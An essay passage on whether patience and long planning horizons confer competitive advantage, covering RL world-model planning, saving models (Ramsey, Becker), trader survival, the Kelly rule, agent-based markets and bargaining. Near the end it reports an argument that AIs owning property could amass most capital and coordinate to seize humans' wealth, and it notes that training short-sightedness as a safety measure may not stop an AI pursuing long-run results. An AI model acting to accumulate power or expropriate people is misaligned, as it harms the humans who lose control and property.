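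More accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of a world model in which an agent moves around two rooms joined by a door. The prediction error below is relative to assuming that nothing moves. Near goals were 25 frames away and far goals were 100.

| One-step prediction error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
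|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

The more accurate models reached near goals more often, but the least accurate model was by far the best at reaching far ones. Within 50 steps, the other two tended to overshoot, and on average they finished farther from the goal than an agent moving at random. These results come from only three models, each trained once, and the least accurate one also used one past frame, while the others used three.

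*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traced the failure to how the planner scored its plans. When the planner used a learned estimate of whether the goal was reachable from the end of each plan, it reached 98% of both near and far goals with the most accurate model. With the less accurate version released by the model's original developers, it reached only 34% using this estimate and 70% using a simpler score based on predicted position.

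Another way to limit compounding error is to make fewer, larger predictions. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) used a model that can jump ahead by varying amounts, and success at far goals in the two-room task rose from 36% to 68%, although this counts only the best of three planners. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model with long time steps was less accurate than a step-by-step model for predictions up to one second ahead, but more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. An agent can also plan less far ahead in states where its model is less reliable, as in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

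### Caring about the future without looking far ahead

Most of these experiments limit only how far ahead an agent computes, so they don't show that caring about the distant future is a handicap. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the agent's long-run aim never changed, and the lower discount factor was a way of achieving it with a poor model. A patient agent that took its limited data into account would choose the lower factor too.

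The planner in *HaM-World* uses a short lookahead to pursue a long-run aim. It adds up the predicted rewards for six steps, then adds a value function, which is a learned estimate of all later reward. The value function does the same job as the evaluation function in a chess program. With the system's discount factor of 0.99, about 94% of the total weight falls on rewards after the sixth step, which the planner never simulates. Because it plans again after every action, it never has to rely on a prediction of the world 20 steps ahead.

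Changing the rewards can have a similar effect. In an example from Tessler and Mannor, one path gives rewards of 0.5 and then 0.5, and another gives 0 and then 2. An agent with a discount factor of 0.2 values them at 0.6 and 0.4, so it takes the path with the lower total. If its designer multiplies every second-step reward by five, the values become 1 and 2, and the agent takes the better path. Tessler and Mannor proved that suitable rewards exist for any discount factor above zero when tasks have a fixed length. Training an AI system to be short-sighted as a safety measure therefore may not stop it from pursuing long-run results if its rewards reflect them.

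Overfitting can also be reduced without shortening the horizon. Arumugam and colleagues had the agent plan at the full discount factor but assume that it would sometimes act at random. This stopped it from relying on plans that work only if the model is exactly right, and the benefits were very similar to those of a shorter horizon.

So the objection is mostly right, and these experiments provide little evidence against patience or distant goals. But a value function doesn't make the future easy to predict, because the agent has to learn it from experience. If that experience is scarce or unrepresentative, the estimate can be as wrong as a long simulation. Someone who designs rewards to make up for an agent's short horizon also needs to know which early actions lead to good results later.

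### What carries over to competition

None of these agents faced a rival, so the results apply most directly to a contest in which two agents work on separate copies of the same problem, with the same small amount of data, and the higher total reward wins. On problems like Jiang and colleagues', an agent that plans at the full horizon would usually lose to one that plans over a few steps, because it relies too heavily on its model. An equally patient agent that tested its model first could avoid this mistake. The argument that a far-sighted agent can always imitate a myopic one requires accurate forecasts for this reason.

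The advantage should shift towards longer horizons as agents learn more. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) showed that experience of related tasks can also lengthen the best horizon, because it improves the agent's model of each new task. In a real contest, the agent that plans furthest ahead may therefore also have the best information.

Rivals that learn could make long plans less reliable again. An agent has to predict what its rivals will do, and if they keep changing their behaviour, its older observations go out of date. The agent might then never collect enough useful data to justify a long horizon, however long the contest lasts.

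Even with perfect information, extra patience may bring no advantage. Lefebvre and Durand point out that in any problem with a finite number of states and actions, there is a discount factor above which the best policy stops changing. In Tessler and Mannor's example with the original rewards, this threshold is one third. Two agents with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99 would both take the path with a reward of 2, so neither would have an advantage.

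## Patient savers and traders in competitive markets

Patience gives its clearest competitive advantage in saving. In Tessler and Mannor's example, two agents with very different discount factors chose the same path, so the more patient one gained nothing. A household, by contrast, can adjust its saving by small amounts, so even a small difference in patience changes how much it saves, and interest compounds the effect. In standard economic models, the most patient household or trader eventually owns almost everything. Those models assume secure property and well-functioning markets, and the link between patience and wealth is much weaker among real people.

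### How patience compounds

Suppose two households live entirely off their investments and earn the same return. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling their spending always adds the same amount to their satisfaction. Whatever the return, each spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each year, where β is its discount factor, and saves the rest. The household with a discount factor of 0.97 spends 3% of its wealth, and the one with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5%.

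If each dollar saved grows to R dollars in a year, the households' wealth changes by factors of 0.97R and 0.95R. R cancels out of the ratio, which after 100 years has grown by

(0.97 / 0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8.0

If the two households start with equal wealth, the patient one owns 89% of their combined wealth after one century and over 98% after two. At first, though, it spends $3 for every $5 the other spends, and its spending takes about 25 years to catch up. The impatient household may still get richer, as it does with a 6% return, but its share of the total falls at the same speed whatever the return.

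A modest difference in returns would cancel this advantage. If the patient household earned 5% a year and the impatient one 7.2%, neither would gain on the other.

### Ramsey's conjecture

Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, considered families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate saves, and its spending keeps rising, while a family whose discount rate is above it runs down its capital, borrows what it can and spends less and less. Ramsey concluded that the economy reaches equilibrium only when society has divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant having all the satisfaction that money can buy.

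This result depends on families that last forever. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs, start work without capital and spend all their savings before they die. In that case, patient people save more over their lives, but each generation starts from nothing, so the capital they hold as a class stays constant and they never take over.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, models long-lived families who earn wages and cannot borrow. This economy has one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else spends exactly what they earn.

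The interest rate brings this about. A household with discount factor β keeps its wealth constant when the return on capital, after wear and tear, is 1/β − 1. That is 3.1% for a household with β = 0.97 and 5.3% for one with β = 0.95. The patient household keeps saving as long as the return is above 3.1%. Its saving adds capital, and each extra machine adds less to output than the last, so the return falls until it reaches 3.1%. By then any less patient household would rather spend its capital than hold it.

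Becker's result describes a possible steady state but doesn't show that the economy reaches it. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proves that it does when households have perfect foresight and adjust their saving continuously. Whatever the initial distribution of capital, there is a date after which the most patient household owns all of it. This holds even if that household starts with nothing, because it can save out of its wages.

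The proof does not carry over to models in which households decide once per period. Mitra and Sorger describe earlier examples in which capital and interest rates keep fluctuating forever and impatient households never permanently lose their capital. In one, the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Impatient households probably still save in these examples because, when wages and returns keep fluctuating, they want to save in good periods for bad ones.

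The ban on borrowing in Becker's economy protects impatient households, who can lose their capital but not their wages. Bewley showed in 1982 that if households can borrow freely, all but the most patient have nothing left to spend after a finite time, because they have pledged all their future wages to their creditors.

### How much error patience can make up for

The households in these models know the future. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, studied traders who disagree about it. In each period one of several outcomes occurs, with fixed probabilities that the traders may misjudge. The market is complete, meaning that for every outcome traders can buy a security that pays one unit if it happens and nothing if it doesn't.

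The study measures a trader's error by the Kullback-Leibler distance between the true probabilities p and the believed probabilities q:

D = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

The sum runs over all outcomes s. D is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. A trader with logarithmic utility puts a fraction q(s) of the invested money on each outcome s, whatever the prices. When s occurs, the trader's wealth is multiplied by q(s)/p(s) relative to that of an equally patient trader with correct beliefs. The average logarithm of that factor is −D, so D is the rate at which the mistaken trader falls behind.

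A trader's survival index is log β − D. Blume and Easley proved that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption falls towards zero. (In one corollary of their 2006 draft, "minimal" is a misprint for "maximal".) For a fair coin, three traders might compare as follows:

| Discount factor β | Believed chance of heads | log β | Error D | Survival index |
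|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| 0.97 | 60% | −0.0305 | 0.0204 | −0.0509 |
| 0.97 | 65% | −0.0305 | 0.0472 | −0.0776 |

The patient trader who believes the chance of heads is 60% narrowly outlasts the accurate trader, while the one who believes it is 65% vanishes. The break-even belief is about 60.1%, so patience can make up for a fairly large mistake.

A narrow lead in the index can take an extremely long time to matter. Each head raises the 60% believer's wealth by 23% relative to the accurate trader's, and each tail lowers it by 18%. After 100 tosses, the 60% believer has gained ground only about 54% of the time. The average gain from the higher index takes about 230,000 tosses to match the typical effect of luck. If each toss takes a year, the theorem's long-run result doesn't predict the outcome of any actual contest between these two. If both traders were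 accurate and had these same two discount factors, luck would play no part, and the more patient one would make the eightfold gain within a century.

The index doesn't include attitudes to risk, even though cautious and bold traders invest quite differently. The proof compares the traders' marginal utilities, the extra satisfaction each would get from one more unit of consumption. Trading drives the ratio of the low-index trader's marginal utility to the high-index trader's towards infinity. Total consumption is limited, so the high-index trader's marginal utility can't fall to zero. However cautious either trader is, the low-index trader's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only as that trader's consumption approaches zero.

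A trader with the highest index may still not survive if other traders share it. With four or more possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the others' beliefs vanishes, because whatever run of outcomes occurs, some trader with more extreme beliefs has bet on it more heavily. An accurate trader can lose in this way to a group of more patient but mistaken traders.

### The Kelly rule and looking one period ahead

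A trader with logarithmic utility needs very little lookahead. Suppose W₀ is the trader's starting wealth and gₜ is the factor by which it changes in period t. After T periods the trader has

log W_T = log W₀ + log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log g_T

Today's choice of investments affects only today's term, so the trader can maximise the expected value of the whole sum by maximising the expected value of each term as it comes, without planning later investments. Over many independent bets, the average of the terms settles close to its expected value, so the same choices also produce the highest long-run growth rate. Investors call this strategy the Kelly rule.

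Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money on heads. The expected logarithm of the growth factor from betting a fraction f of one's wealth is

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

The expected logarithm of wealth is highest at f = 0.2, where f is the fraction of wealth bet on each toss. A gambler who bets 20% each time and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses ends with 7.5 times the starting money. Betting 50% each time gives a higher expected gain per toss, 10% of wealth against 4%, but the same 100 tosses leave about 3% of the starting money. The logarithm accounts for how a run of losses shrinks the amount available for later bets.

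The rule determines how to divide investments among assets, but not how much to save. Two traders with logarithmic utility, equal beliefs and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.97 will hold the same mix of assets. The second still comes to dominate the market, because that trader reinvests a larger share of wealth each year. The advantage comes entirely from patience, and a lookahead depth of one period is enough. Investors with a different attitude to risk may need to look further ahead and consider how today's investments will fit with future opportunities.

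### What can stop patient savers from winning

Most real markets are incomplete, because people can't bet on every possible outcome. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that in such markets, attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and the market no longer reliably selects for accurate beliefs. In the example they find most compelling, a trader who is overoptimistic about returns saves too much and comes to dominate, without being unusually patient or forecasting well. Their results for complete markets can also fail if the economy grows too quickly.

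Population growth can let less patient people keep some capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy in which newcomers arrive with nothing and existing households don't care about them. Depending on the conditions, the economy settles either into Ramsey's division or into a state in which less patient people also own capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move it from the first to the second. A plausible explanation for the effect of population growth is that newcomers dilute the patient group's holdings. For the group's capital per head to stay constant, each patient household's wealth has to grow, which requires a return above the household's own rate of impatience. That return may be high enough for less patient people to save too.

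Taxes can work more directly. In the example of the two households, a yearly tax of about 2% on only the patient household's savings would stop the wealth ratio from growing, but taxing both households' savings at that rate would not change how fast the ratio grows.

Patient savers also need someone to protect their property for as long as they wait, while households that spend their wealth sooner have less to lose. If a household faces a 1% chance each year of losing everything to war, revolution or confiscation, it has only a 37% chance of keeping its fortune for a century.

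Investors can also lose control of their money before a correct bet pays off. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, modelled this problem for arbitrageurs, traders who buy underpriced assets and wait for the price to recover. Most arbitrageurs manage other people's money. When a bet loses money for a while, their clients can't tell whether the manager is unlucky or incompetent, so they may sensibly withdraw some of their funds.

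Their numerical example has three periods and an asset that will certainly be worth 1 in the last. Pessimistic traders have pushed its price down, and the arbitrageurs, who know its true value, invest their entire fund of 0.2. This raises the price to 0.9. If the pessimism then deepens, the price falls to 0.764. The fall cuts the fund to about 0.170, and withdrawals reduce it to 0.164. The arbitrageurs could now make a certain profit of 31% by holding for one more period, but they have to sell nearly 4% of their holdings to pay the withdrawals, and these sales lower the price further.

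In the example, the arbitrageurs protect themselves by keeping some cash if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%. At 50%, they invest only 0.174 at first and buy more after the price falls. Below 35%, investing everything is worth the risk, so even a trader who judges the odds correctly will sometimes have to sell at the worst time.

Shleifer and Vishny expect established funds to earn more than new ones, since investors who trust a fund's record are slower to withdraw. Some funds also forbid withdrawals for one to three years. A fund's planning horizon therefore depends on how patient its investors are, however far ahead its manager can see. This seriously limits the case for patience but doesn't reverse it, because arbitrageurs in the model still make money on average, and one who invested only personal savings could wait.

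### Patience and wealth in Denmark

In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues tested whether patient people are richer. In February 2015, 3,620 Danes in their thirties and early forties, who had lived in Copenhagen as children, took part in an online experiment with real money. In the main task, each person had ten blocks of points that would pay out in 8 weeks, and could delay any of them to 16 weeks in exchange for 5% to 25% more. The researchers measured patience by the average share of blocks a person delayed. They linked these choices to official records of each person's wealth.

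The most patient third of participants ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third, a gap that was stable from 2001 to 2015. Going from the lowest patience score to the highest corresponded to a rise of 11.4 percentiles, or 8.5 after the researchers controlled for education, income, school grades, parents' wealth and other factors. The same difference in patience was associated with about 215,000 kroner (roughly $33,000) of extra wealth, half of what the median participant owned.

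These differences are substantial, but patience explained only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank. People whose parents were in the richest third ranked 15 percentiles higher than those whose parents were in the poorest third, about twice the gap for patience. Among people with less than a month's income in cash or similar assets, patience had no clear link with wealth. This fits Becker's model, in which every household except the most patient ends up without capital, no matter how impatient it is.

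People can't be randomly assigned to be patient, so the study can't show conclusively that patience caused the extra wealth. Wealth might instead make people patient. But Epper and colleagues found a similar pattern among 2,548 older Danes who had answered a question about patience at age 18 to 21, about 30 years before the researchers looked at their wealth.

The small explained variation is weaker evidence against Ramsey than it may seem. After twenty years of saving, a household with a discount factor of 0.97 would be only 1.5 times as rich as one with a factor of 0.95, and most participants had been adults for about that long. The experiment also measured patience over periods of only weeks. Participants' choices implied average discount rates of 39% to 51% a year, and anyone who applied such rates to lifetime saving would keep little wealth at ordinary interest rates. The scores are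 therefore more useful for ranking people by patience than for predicting how fast their wealth will diverge.

### Patient capital in an automated economy

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that patience will matter much more once machines can do all the work. Until now, capital accumulation has limited its own effect on inequality. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital builds up, returns fall and wages rise. If robots can use the hammers too, returns need not fall, and nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of capital.

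In Becker's economy, the patient household drives the return down until the others give up their capital, though they still earn wages. In an automated economy with a steady 20% return, by contrast, the household with a discount factor of 0.95 would grow 14% richer every year while its share of wealth shrank. A household without capital would have almost no income unless someone gave it money.

Trammell and Patel expect future wealth to belong to people who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the share of wealth owned by roughly Kelly investors almost certainly approaches 100% in the long run. They advise people who aren't already rich but want a large share to take unusually big risks, even though most who try will lose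 their money.

Starting wealth may matter more than patience for centuries. According to figures in their essay, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%, so the average household in the first group owns about 2,700 times as much as the average household in the second. With equal returns and the discount factors used above, a patient household that started with the poorer group's average would need about 380 years to catch up with an impatient one that started with the richer group's. The rich also tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies, so the patient household might never catch up.

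Restricting what heirs can spend matters because large fortunes have often ended when somebody spent them. Such spending may help explain Hanson's observation that few groups have used high investment returns to buy influence over the distant future. If people no longer earned wages, a family that spent its fortune could hardly rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more people to use trusts that prevent quick spending, and note that an AI agent may be easier to commit to a policy than a person is. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

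In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital will grow without limit. For that to happen, the return on capital would always have to exceed depreciation plus the reward that savers require for waiting, however much capital had accumulated. A shortage of land or energy could eventually push the return below that level. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return that investors need. Capital's share of income might then stop rising at 60% or 70%, and workers would still earn wages.

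That is a good objection to the claim that labour income will disappear, but it doesn't undermine the advantage that patient owners have over less patient ones. Capital also stops growing in Becker's steady state, and the most patient household still owns all of it. Albrecht adds a reason to think that everyone else would have something to live on.

Governments could also limit the advantage. Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, and discuss a minimum spending rate that would stop heavy savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. But owners can move their investments abroad. If two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, investors might put all their new money in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. The tax would therefore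 need international agreement. If governments permanently capped inequality, Trammell and Patel think the people with the most children might come to dominate instead.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises but finds the premises implausible. Humans would have to remain the main owners of capital, stay in control of their decisions and have property rights that others respect indefinitely, even over whole galaxies. If AIs can own property, Mowshowitz argues, they will earn the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital. If humans keep most of the wealth after losing their economic and military power, AIs may coordinate to take it from them while respecting one another's property. Wealthy groups without power have often had their property taken. A saver who accumulates a fortune for centuries gives others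 a growing reason to seize it, and the models of Ramsey and Becker leave out this possibility.

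## Simple and sophisticated forecasters in simulated economies

In the market that Blume and Easley analysed with their survival index, accurate traders outlast equally patient traders who are mistaken. But those traders bet on events whose probabilities don't depend on anyone's expectations, while prices and sales partly do. If most farmers expect wheat to be expensive next year, they plant more of it, and it turns out cheap. When forecasts affect outcomes, better forecasting can lose much of its advantage, and in some simulated economies simple forecasters survive or even do better than sophisticated ones.

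Economists often study this feedback with agent-based models. A computer program represents each firm or investor separately, gives it a decision rule, calculates the resulting prices and sales, and repeats the process for many periods. Rules that earn more tend to spread because, depending on the model, agents switch to them, their users grow richer, or new firms replace bankrupt ones. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that this kind of competition would drive irrational speculators out of a market.

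### Paying for a perfect forecast

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) models producers who choose between forecasts according to past performance. Its main example is a crop that takes one period to grow, so producers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. They can use the last price as a free forecast or pay for a perfect one. After each harvest, they see the profits from both forecasts, and most choose the more profitable one.

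Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, sets out the equations. Producers supply s units for each unit of price they expect, and consumers buy d units less for each unit the price rises. Let x be the gap between the actual price and the price at which supply and demand would balance, and let n be the share of producers who pay for the forecast. Then

xₜ = −(1 − n)s xₜ₋₁ / (d + ns)

In one of Hommes's examples, s is 1.35 and d is 0.5. If nobody pays, each gap is 2.7 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction. A high price leads producers to plant too much, the glut lowers the next price, and producers then plant too little.

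A producer with a perfect forecast earns s/2 times the square of the naive forecast's error more than a naive producer, before paying the fee. With a fee of 1, the forecast is worth buying when that error is above about 1.2. Suppose the price starts 0.1 too high and all producers switch to whichever forecast was more profitable in the last period:

| Period | Forecast in use | Price gap | Error of the naive forecast | Extra profit from a perfect forecast, before the fee |
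|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naive | −0.27 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Naive | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Naive | −1.97 | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| 4 | Perfect | 0 | 1.97 | 2.62 |
| 5 | Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By period 3, the naive producers' mistakes cost them far more than the fee, so everyone buys the forecast and the price returns to balance. By period 5, last period's price is as accurate as the perfect forecast, so everyone stops paying for it. The next small disturbance to demand starts the swings again.

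Accurate forecasts are therefore most valuable when few producers have them. Once they are common, they steady the price, and naive producers benefit from that stability without paying for a forecast. When producers respond strongly but imperfectly to profits, the market can keep alternating between calm and turbulence even without outside shocks. When they respond weakly, the price settles and some producers keep paying for a forecast they don't need.

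The naive producers' advantage comes entirely from the fee. If perfect forecasts are free, producers who use them never earn less than naive producers, and the price always settles. Half the producers still end up using the naive forecast, because both forecasts are the same at a steady price.

The model varies forecasting skill and its cost. It doesn't test patience or forward planning, because every producer looks only one harvest ahead and judges forecasts by the latest harvest's profit. Its results apply to patience and planning only if looking further ahead also costs something and becomes less useful as others do it.

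### Long and short memories in a stock market

In LeBaron (1999), *Evolution and Time Horizons in an Agent-Based Stock Market*, "horizon" means how much past data investors use to judge their trading rules. An investor with a short horizon looks only at recent results. All the investors maximise their satisfaction over an infinite future, so they don't differ in how far ahead their goals lie. *Asset Pricing Model with Heterogeneous Investment* describes LeBaron's meaning as completely unrelated to a horizon that extends into the future.

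LeBaron's investors divide their money between a stock and a safe asset, and richer investors move the price more. Poorer ones drop out, and their replacements are more likely to have the memory lengths of the rich. *Calibrating an Agent-Based Financial Market to Macroeconomic Time Series* (LeBaron, 2002) describes a version of this market adjusted to match American dividends. Long-memory investors had difficulty taking over, although one might expect the longest memory to win in a stable market, where more data should lead to better decisions. Different types of investors came and went as their relative performance changed.

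A later model, in LeBaron's *Heterogeneous Gain Learning and the Dynamics of Asset Prices* (2010), has 16,000 investors and 4,000 forecasting rules. Each rule gives past data a weight that halves every 1, 2.5, 7, 18 or 50 years. Five-year-old data counts for about 3% as much as today's when the weight halves every year, and 93% as much when it halves every 50 years. Investors using successful rules gain wealth, and investors can also switch to rules that have performed better.

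In a simulation of nearly 4,000 years, long memory did well in some forms but didn't displace short memory. No single memory length won among investors who followed price trends or compared prices with dividends. Long memories did win among investors who predicted returns from the previous three weeks, but this group held very little wealth. Nearly half of all wealth belonged to a buy-and-hold strategy based on long-run averages.

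When LeBaron allowed only long-memory investors, the market settled into the steady behaviour that standard theory predicts. When short-memory investors were included too, calm and turbulent periods came in clusters. Recent price swings in such a market contain useful information about risk, which probably helps short-memory investors survive. Two of the three groups tended to use short memories when estimating risk.

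These investors all spend the same fraction of their wealth and choose their investments by looking one week ahead, so LeBaron's model provides little evidence about whether patience or planning gives investors an advantage. It does show that an agent with more information about the past may gain little if its rivals keep changing the market.

### Firms that estimate their own demand

*Rational Heuristics?* (Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues, 2020) simulated an economy with 200 firms making consumer goods, 50 making machines, and 10 banks. Each of the 50 runs lasted 600 periods. The machine makers kept inventing better machines at random, which changed the other firms' costs and market shares. Consumer-goods firms forecast their own demand one period ahead and used the forecast to decide how much to produce and invest. A firm that overestimated demand paid for goods it couldn't sell, while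 one that underestimated it lost customers.

Suppose a firm sold 100 units last period and expected to sell 100 this period, but received orders for 110. The naive rule forecasts 110 for the next period. The adaptive rule corrects 65% of the last error, giving 106.5. A weak trend rule adds 40% of the latest rise, giving 114, and a strong trend rule adds 130%, giving 123. Dosi and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated version of the adaptive rule, in which firms estimated the correction from their own last 5 to 40 observations. Firms without enough data kept using 65%.

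The errors below are averages of the squared forecast error, measured relative to the amount the firm planned to have available:

| Rule available to firms | Average squared error | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.072 | 4.7% |
| Adaptive | 0.069 | 6.1% |
| Weak trend | 0.133 | 3.2% |
| Strong trend | 0.557 | 11.0% |
| Estimated correction | 0.544 | 21.4% |

With the estimated correction, firms using the statistical method had an average squared error of 0.685, or a typical miss of about 83%. The newer firms still using the simple rule had an average squared error of 0.082, or a typical miss of about 29%. Because older firms might differ from new ones in other ways, Dosi and colleagues ran a fairer test. Once firms were old enough to use the statistical method, a randomly chosen half adopted it and the rest kept the simple rule. The statistical forecasters were less profitable and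 made up 97% of the firms in the bottom tenth by market share.

More data made the statistical forecasters' predictions worse. Dosi and colleagues attribute this partly to constant technological change, which makes old data misleading, and partly to using a linear equation to describe a complicated economy. Yet when they made innovations smaller and rarer, the forecasters' error fell only from 0.69 to 0.58, so technological change doesn't seem to explain most of the problem.

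Feedback between firms looks more important. Workers in the model spend all their wages, so a firm that produces too much raises demand for other firms, and one that cuts back lowers it. Overreactions can spread this way. When Dosi and colleagues made firms wait for 30 observations instead of 5 before using the statistical method, the share using it fell from 79% to 20%, and both types of firm made smaller errors.

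Sophisticated forecasting looks considerably better in another of their experiments, in which firms compared how well the two methods had predicted the last period and used the better one. They rejected the statistical method 56% of the time, and the average squared error fell by 88%, to about 0.065, slightly lower than when every firm used the simple adaptive rule. When firms kept the statistical method unless its error was more than 20% higher than the other method's, the average fell to about 0.035, half the figure for the simple rule. Having the statistical method available may therefore have helped, although relying on it without checking it led to larger errors.

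That fits the argument that a far-sighted agent can imitate a myopic one if it can tell when to do so. But that can be hard to tell. In a different test, firms stopped using the statistical method only when a standard statistical check suggested that their market had changed. Their average squared error was still 3.5 times as high as with the simple rule.

Like the other two models, this one varies how agents forecast, but every forecast covers only one period. It gives reason to doubt that more elaborate calculation helps, but it isn't evidence against patience or long-term plans. Dosi and colleagues also accept that a single sophisticated firm might gain when all the others are naive, even if everyone does worse once the method spreads. So competition could favour sophisticated forecasting at first and undermine it later.

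### How much the modellers' choices matter

These results follow partly from the rules the modellers chose. In Brock and Hommes's market, the cycles occur only if accurate forecasts carry a fee and supply responds to price more strongly than demand does. Adding another forecast can also change the outcome. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, gave producers a free adaptive forecast as well. If that forecast puts enough weight on older prices, the market can settle down after small disturbances, and a perfect forecast would then no longer be worth its fee.

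The objection is stronger against Dosi and colleagues' broader conclusion that simple rules are the rational choice in a complex economy. Their sophisticated firms use one linear equation and at most 40 observations, and the failure of this poor method leaves open whether better ones would succeed. Language models running simulated companies are less restricted because they can change their approach as they go.

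Dosi and colleagues defend their model partly by showing that it reproduces 17 known patterns in real economies, such as mild recessions interrupted by occasional deep ones. LeBaron's market also produces clusters of volatility like those in real stock prices. These matches make the models more believable as descriptions of feedback, but quite different rules can produce the same patterns. Dosi and colleagues declined to rank their rules by how well they fit real data, partly because they could not tell from the data which was right.

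The general mechanism depends less on the details. If accurate forecasts cost money and using them makes an economy easier to predict, each new user makes the forecasts less valuable to everyone else. Whether simple forecasters survive depends on how much accurate forecasts cost and on whether sophisticated agents make the economy calmer, as in Brock and Hommes's market, or more volatile, as in Dosi and colleagues' model.

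### Changing how far ahead agents look

A few models do vary how far ahead agents look. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) studied a market with two agents. The market maker represents dealers, who provide trading opportunities, and decides how strongly trades move the price. The market taker represents the dealers' customers and decides how much to buy or sell. Each agent wants to increase its wealth, which includes its shares valued at the current market price.

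If an agent holds I shares at price P and expects trading to push the price up by a fraction κ in the next round, it expects to gain κPI. With a price of 100 and an expected rise of 1%, an agent with 50 shares expects to gain 50. Both agents therefore benefit from pushing the price up, even without agreeing to cooperate, and they can learn to keep it above the level that outside news would justify.

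Foscari and colleagues found that agents had the same incentive whether they cared only about the next round or about wealth over an infinite future, so looking further ahead gave them no reason to behave differently. The model doesn't have myopic and far-sighted agents compete, so it can't show which would earn more. It also counts paper gains, which the agents couldn't all realize by selling their shares at the inflated price, because the total amount of cash is fixed. A far-sighted agent that planned to cash out before the others might act differently.

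In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues varied how far ahead investors forecast. Their theory predicts that shorter horizons make prices more volatile, and their laboratory experiment supported it. An investor who plans to sell soon depends mostly on the resale price, while one who holds an asset for longer gets more of its value from dividends. With a discount factor of 0.95, an investor who expects the resale price to be 10 higher would pay 9.5 more now if the sale is one period away, but only about 6 more if it is ten periods away. Expectations about future prices therefore feed back more strongly into current prices when horizons are short.

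However, Evans and colleagues tested how stable prices were, not which investors earned more. Long-horizon investors may steady a market without profiting from it, since short-horizon investors trade at the same steadier prices.

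## Patient players against impatient and learning opponents

In a large market, patient and impatient investors trade at the same prices. When two parties deal directly, the terms can depend on how patient each one is. In theory, patience helps an agent bargain for better terms and benefit from building a reputation, as long as its opponent is less patient. An agent that plans ahead can also exploit an opponent that learns only from its own past results, although some ways of learning prevent this.

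### Dividing a sum of money

Economists often analyse bargaining with a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two players must agree on how to divide $100. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. After a rejection they swap roles, and they continue until one accepts. Each rejection delays payment by a round, which multiplies the value of the money by δ₁ for player 1 and δ₂ for player 2.

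The outcome depends on what each player would accept, as Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, shows. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 2 can reject an offer and get y a round later, which is worth δ₂y now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that much and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δ₂y

By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting this into the first equation gives

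x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.95 and player 2 has 0.9, player 1 keeps 0.1/0.145, or about 69%. If they exchange discount factors, player 1 keeps 0.05/0.145, or about 34%. So the patient player gets 69% when proposing and 66% when responding.

Proposing first helps because the other player has to wait a round to make a counteroffer. If both players have the same discount factor δ, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), which is 52.6% when δ is 0.9 and 50.3% when δ is 0.99. If the rounds were ten times shorter, it would hardly matter who proposed first, but the patient player in the example would still get about 67%.

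Player 2 accepts the first offer in this model, so nobody waits. The patient player gains just from being willing to wait, and so doesn't run the risks that patient savers run over decades. But the result holds only for two players. Ray explains that with three or more, sufficiently patient players can sustain many different divisions, including one in which a single player takes everything. For three players with the same discount factor, a factor above 0.5 is enough.

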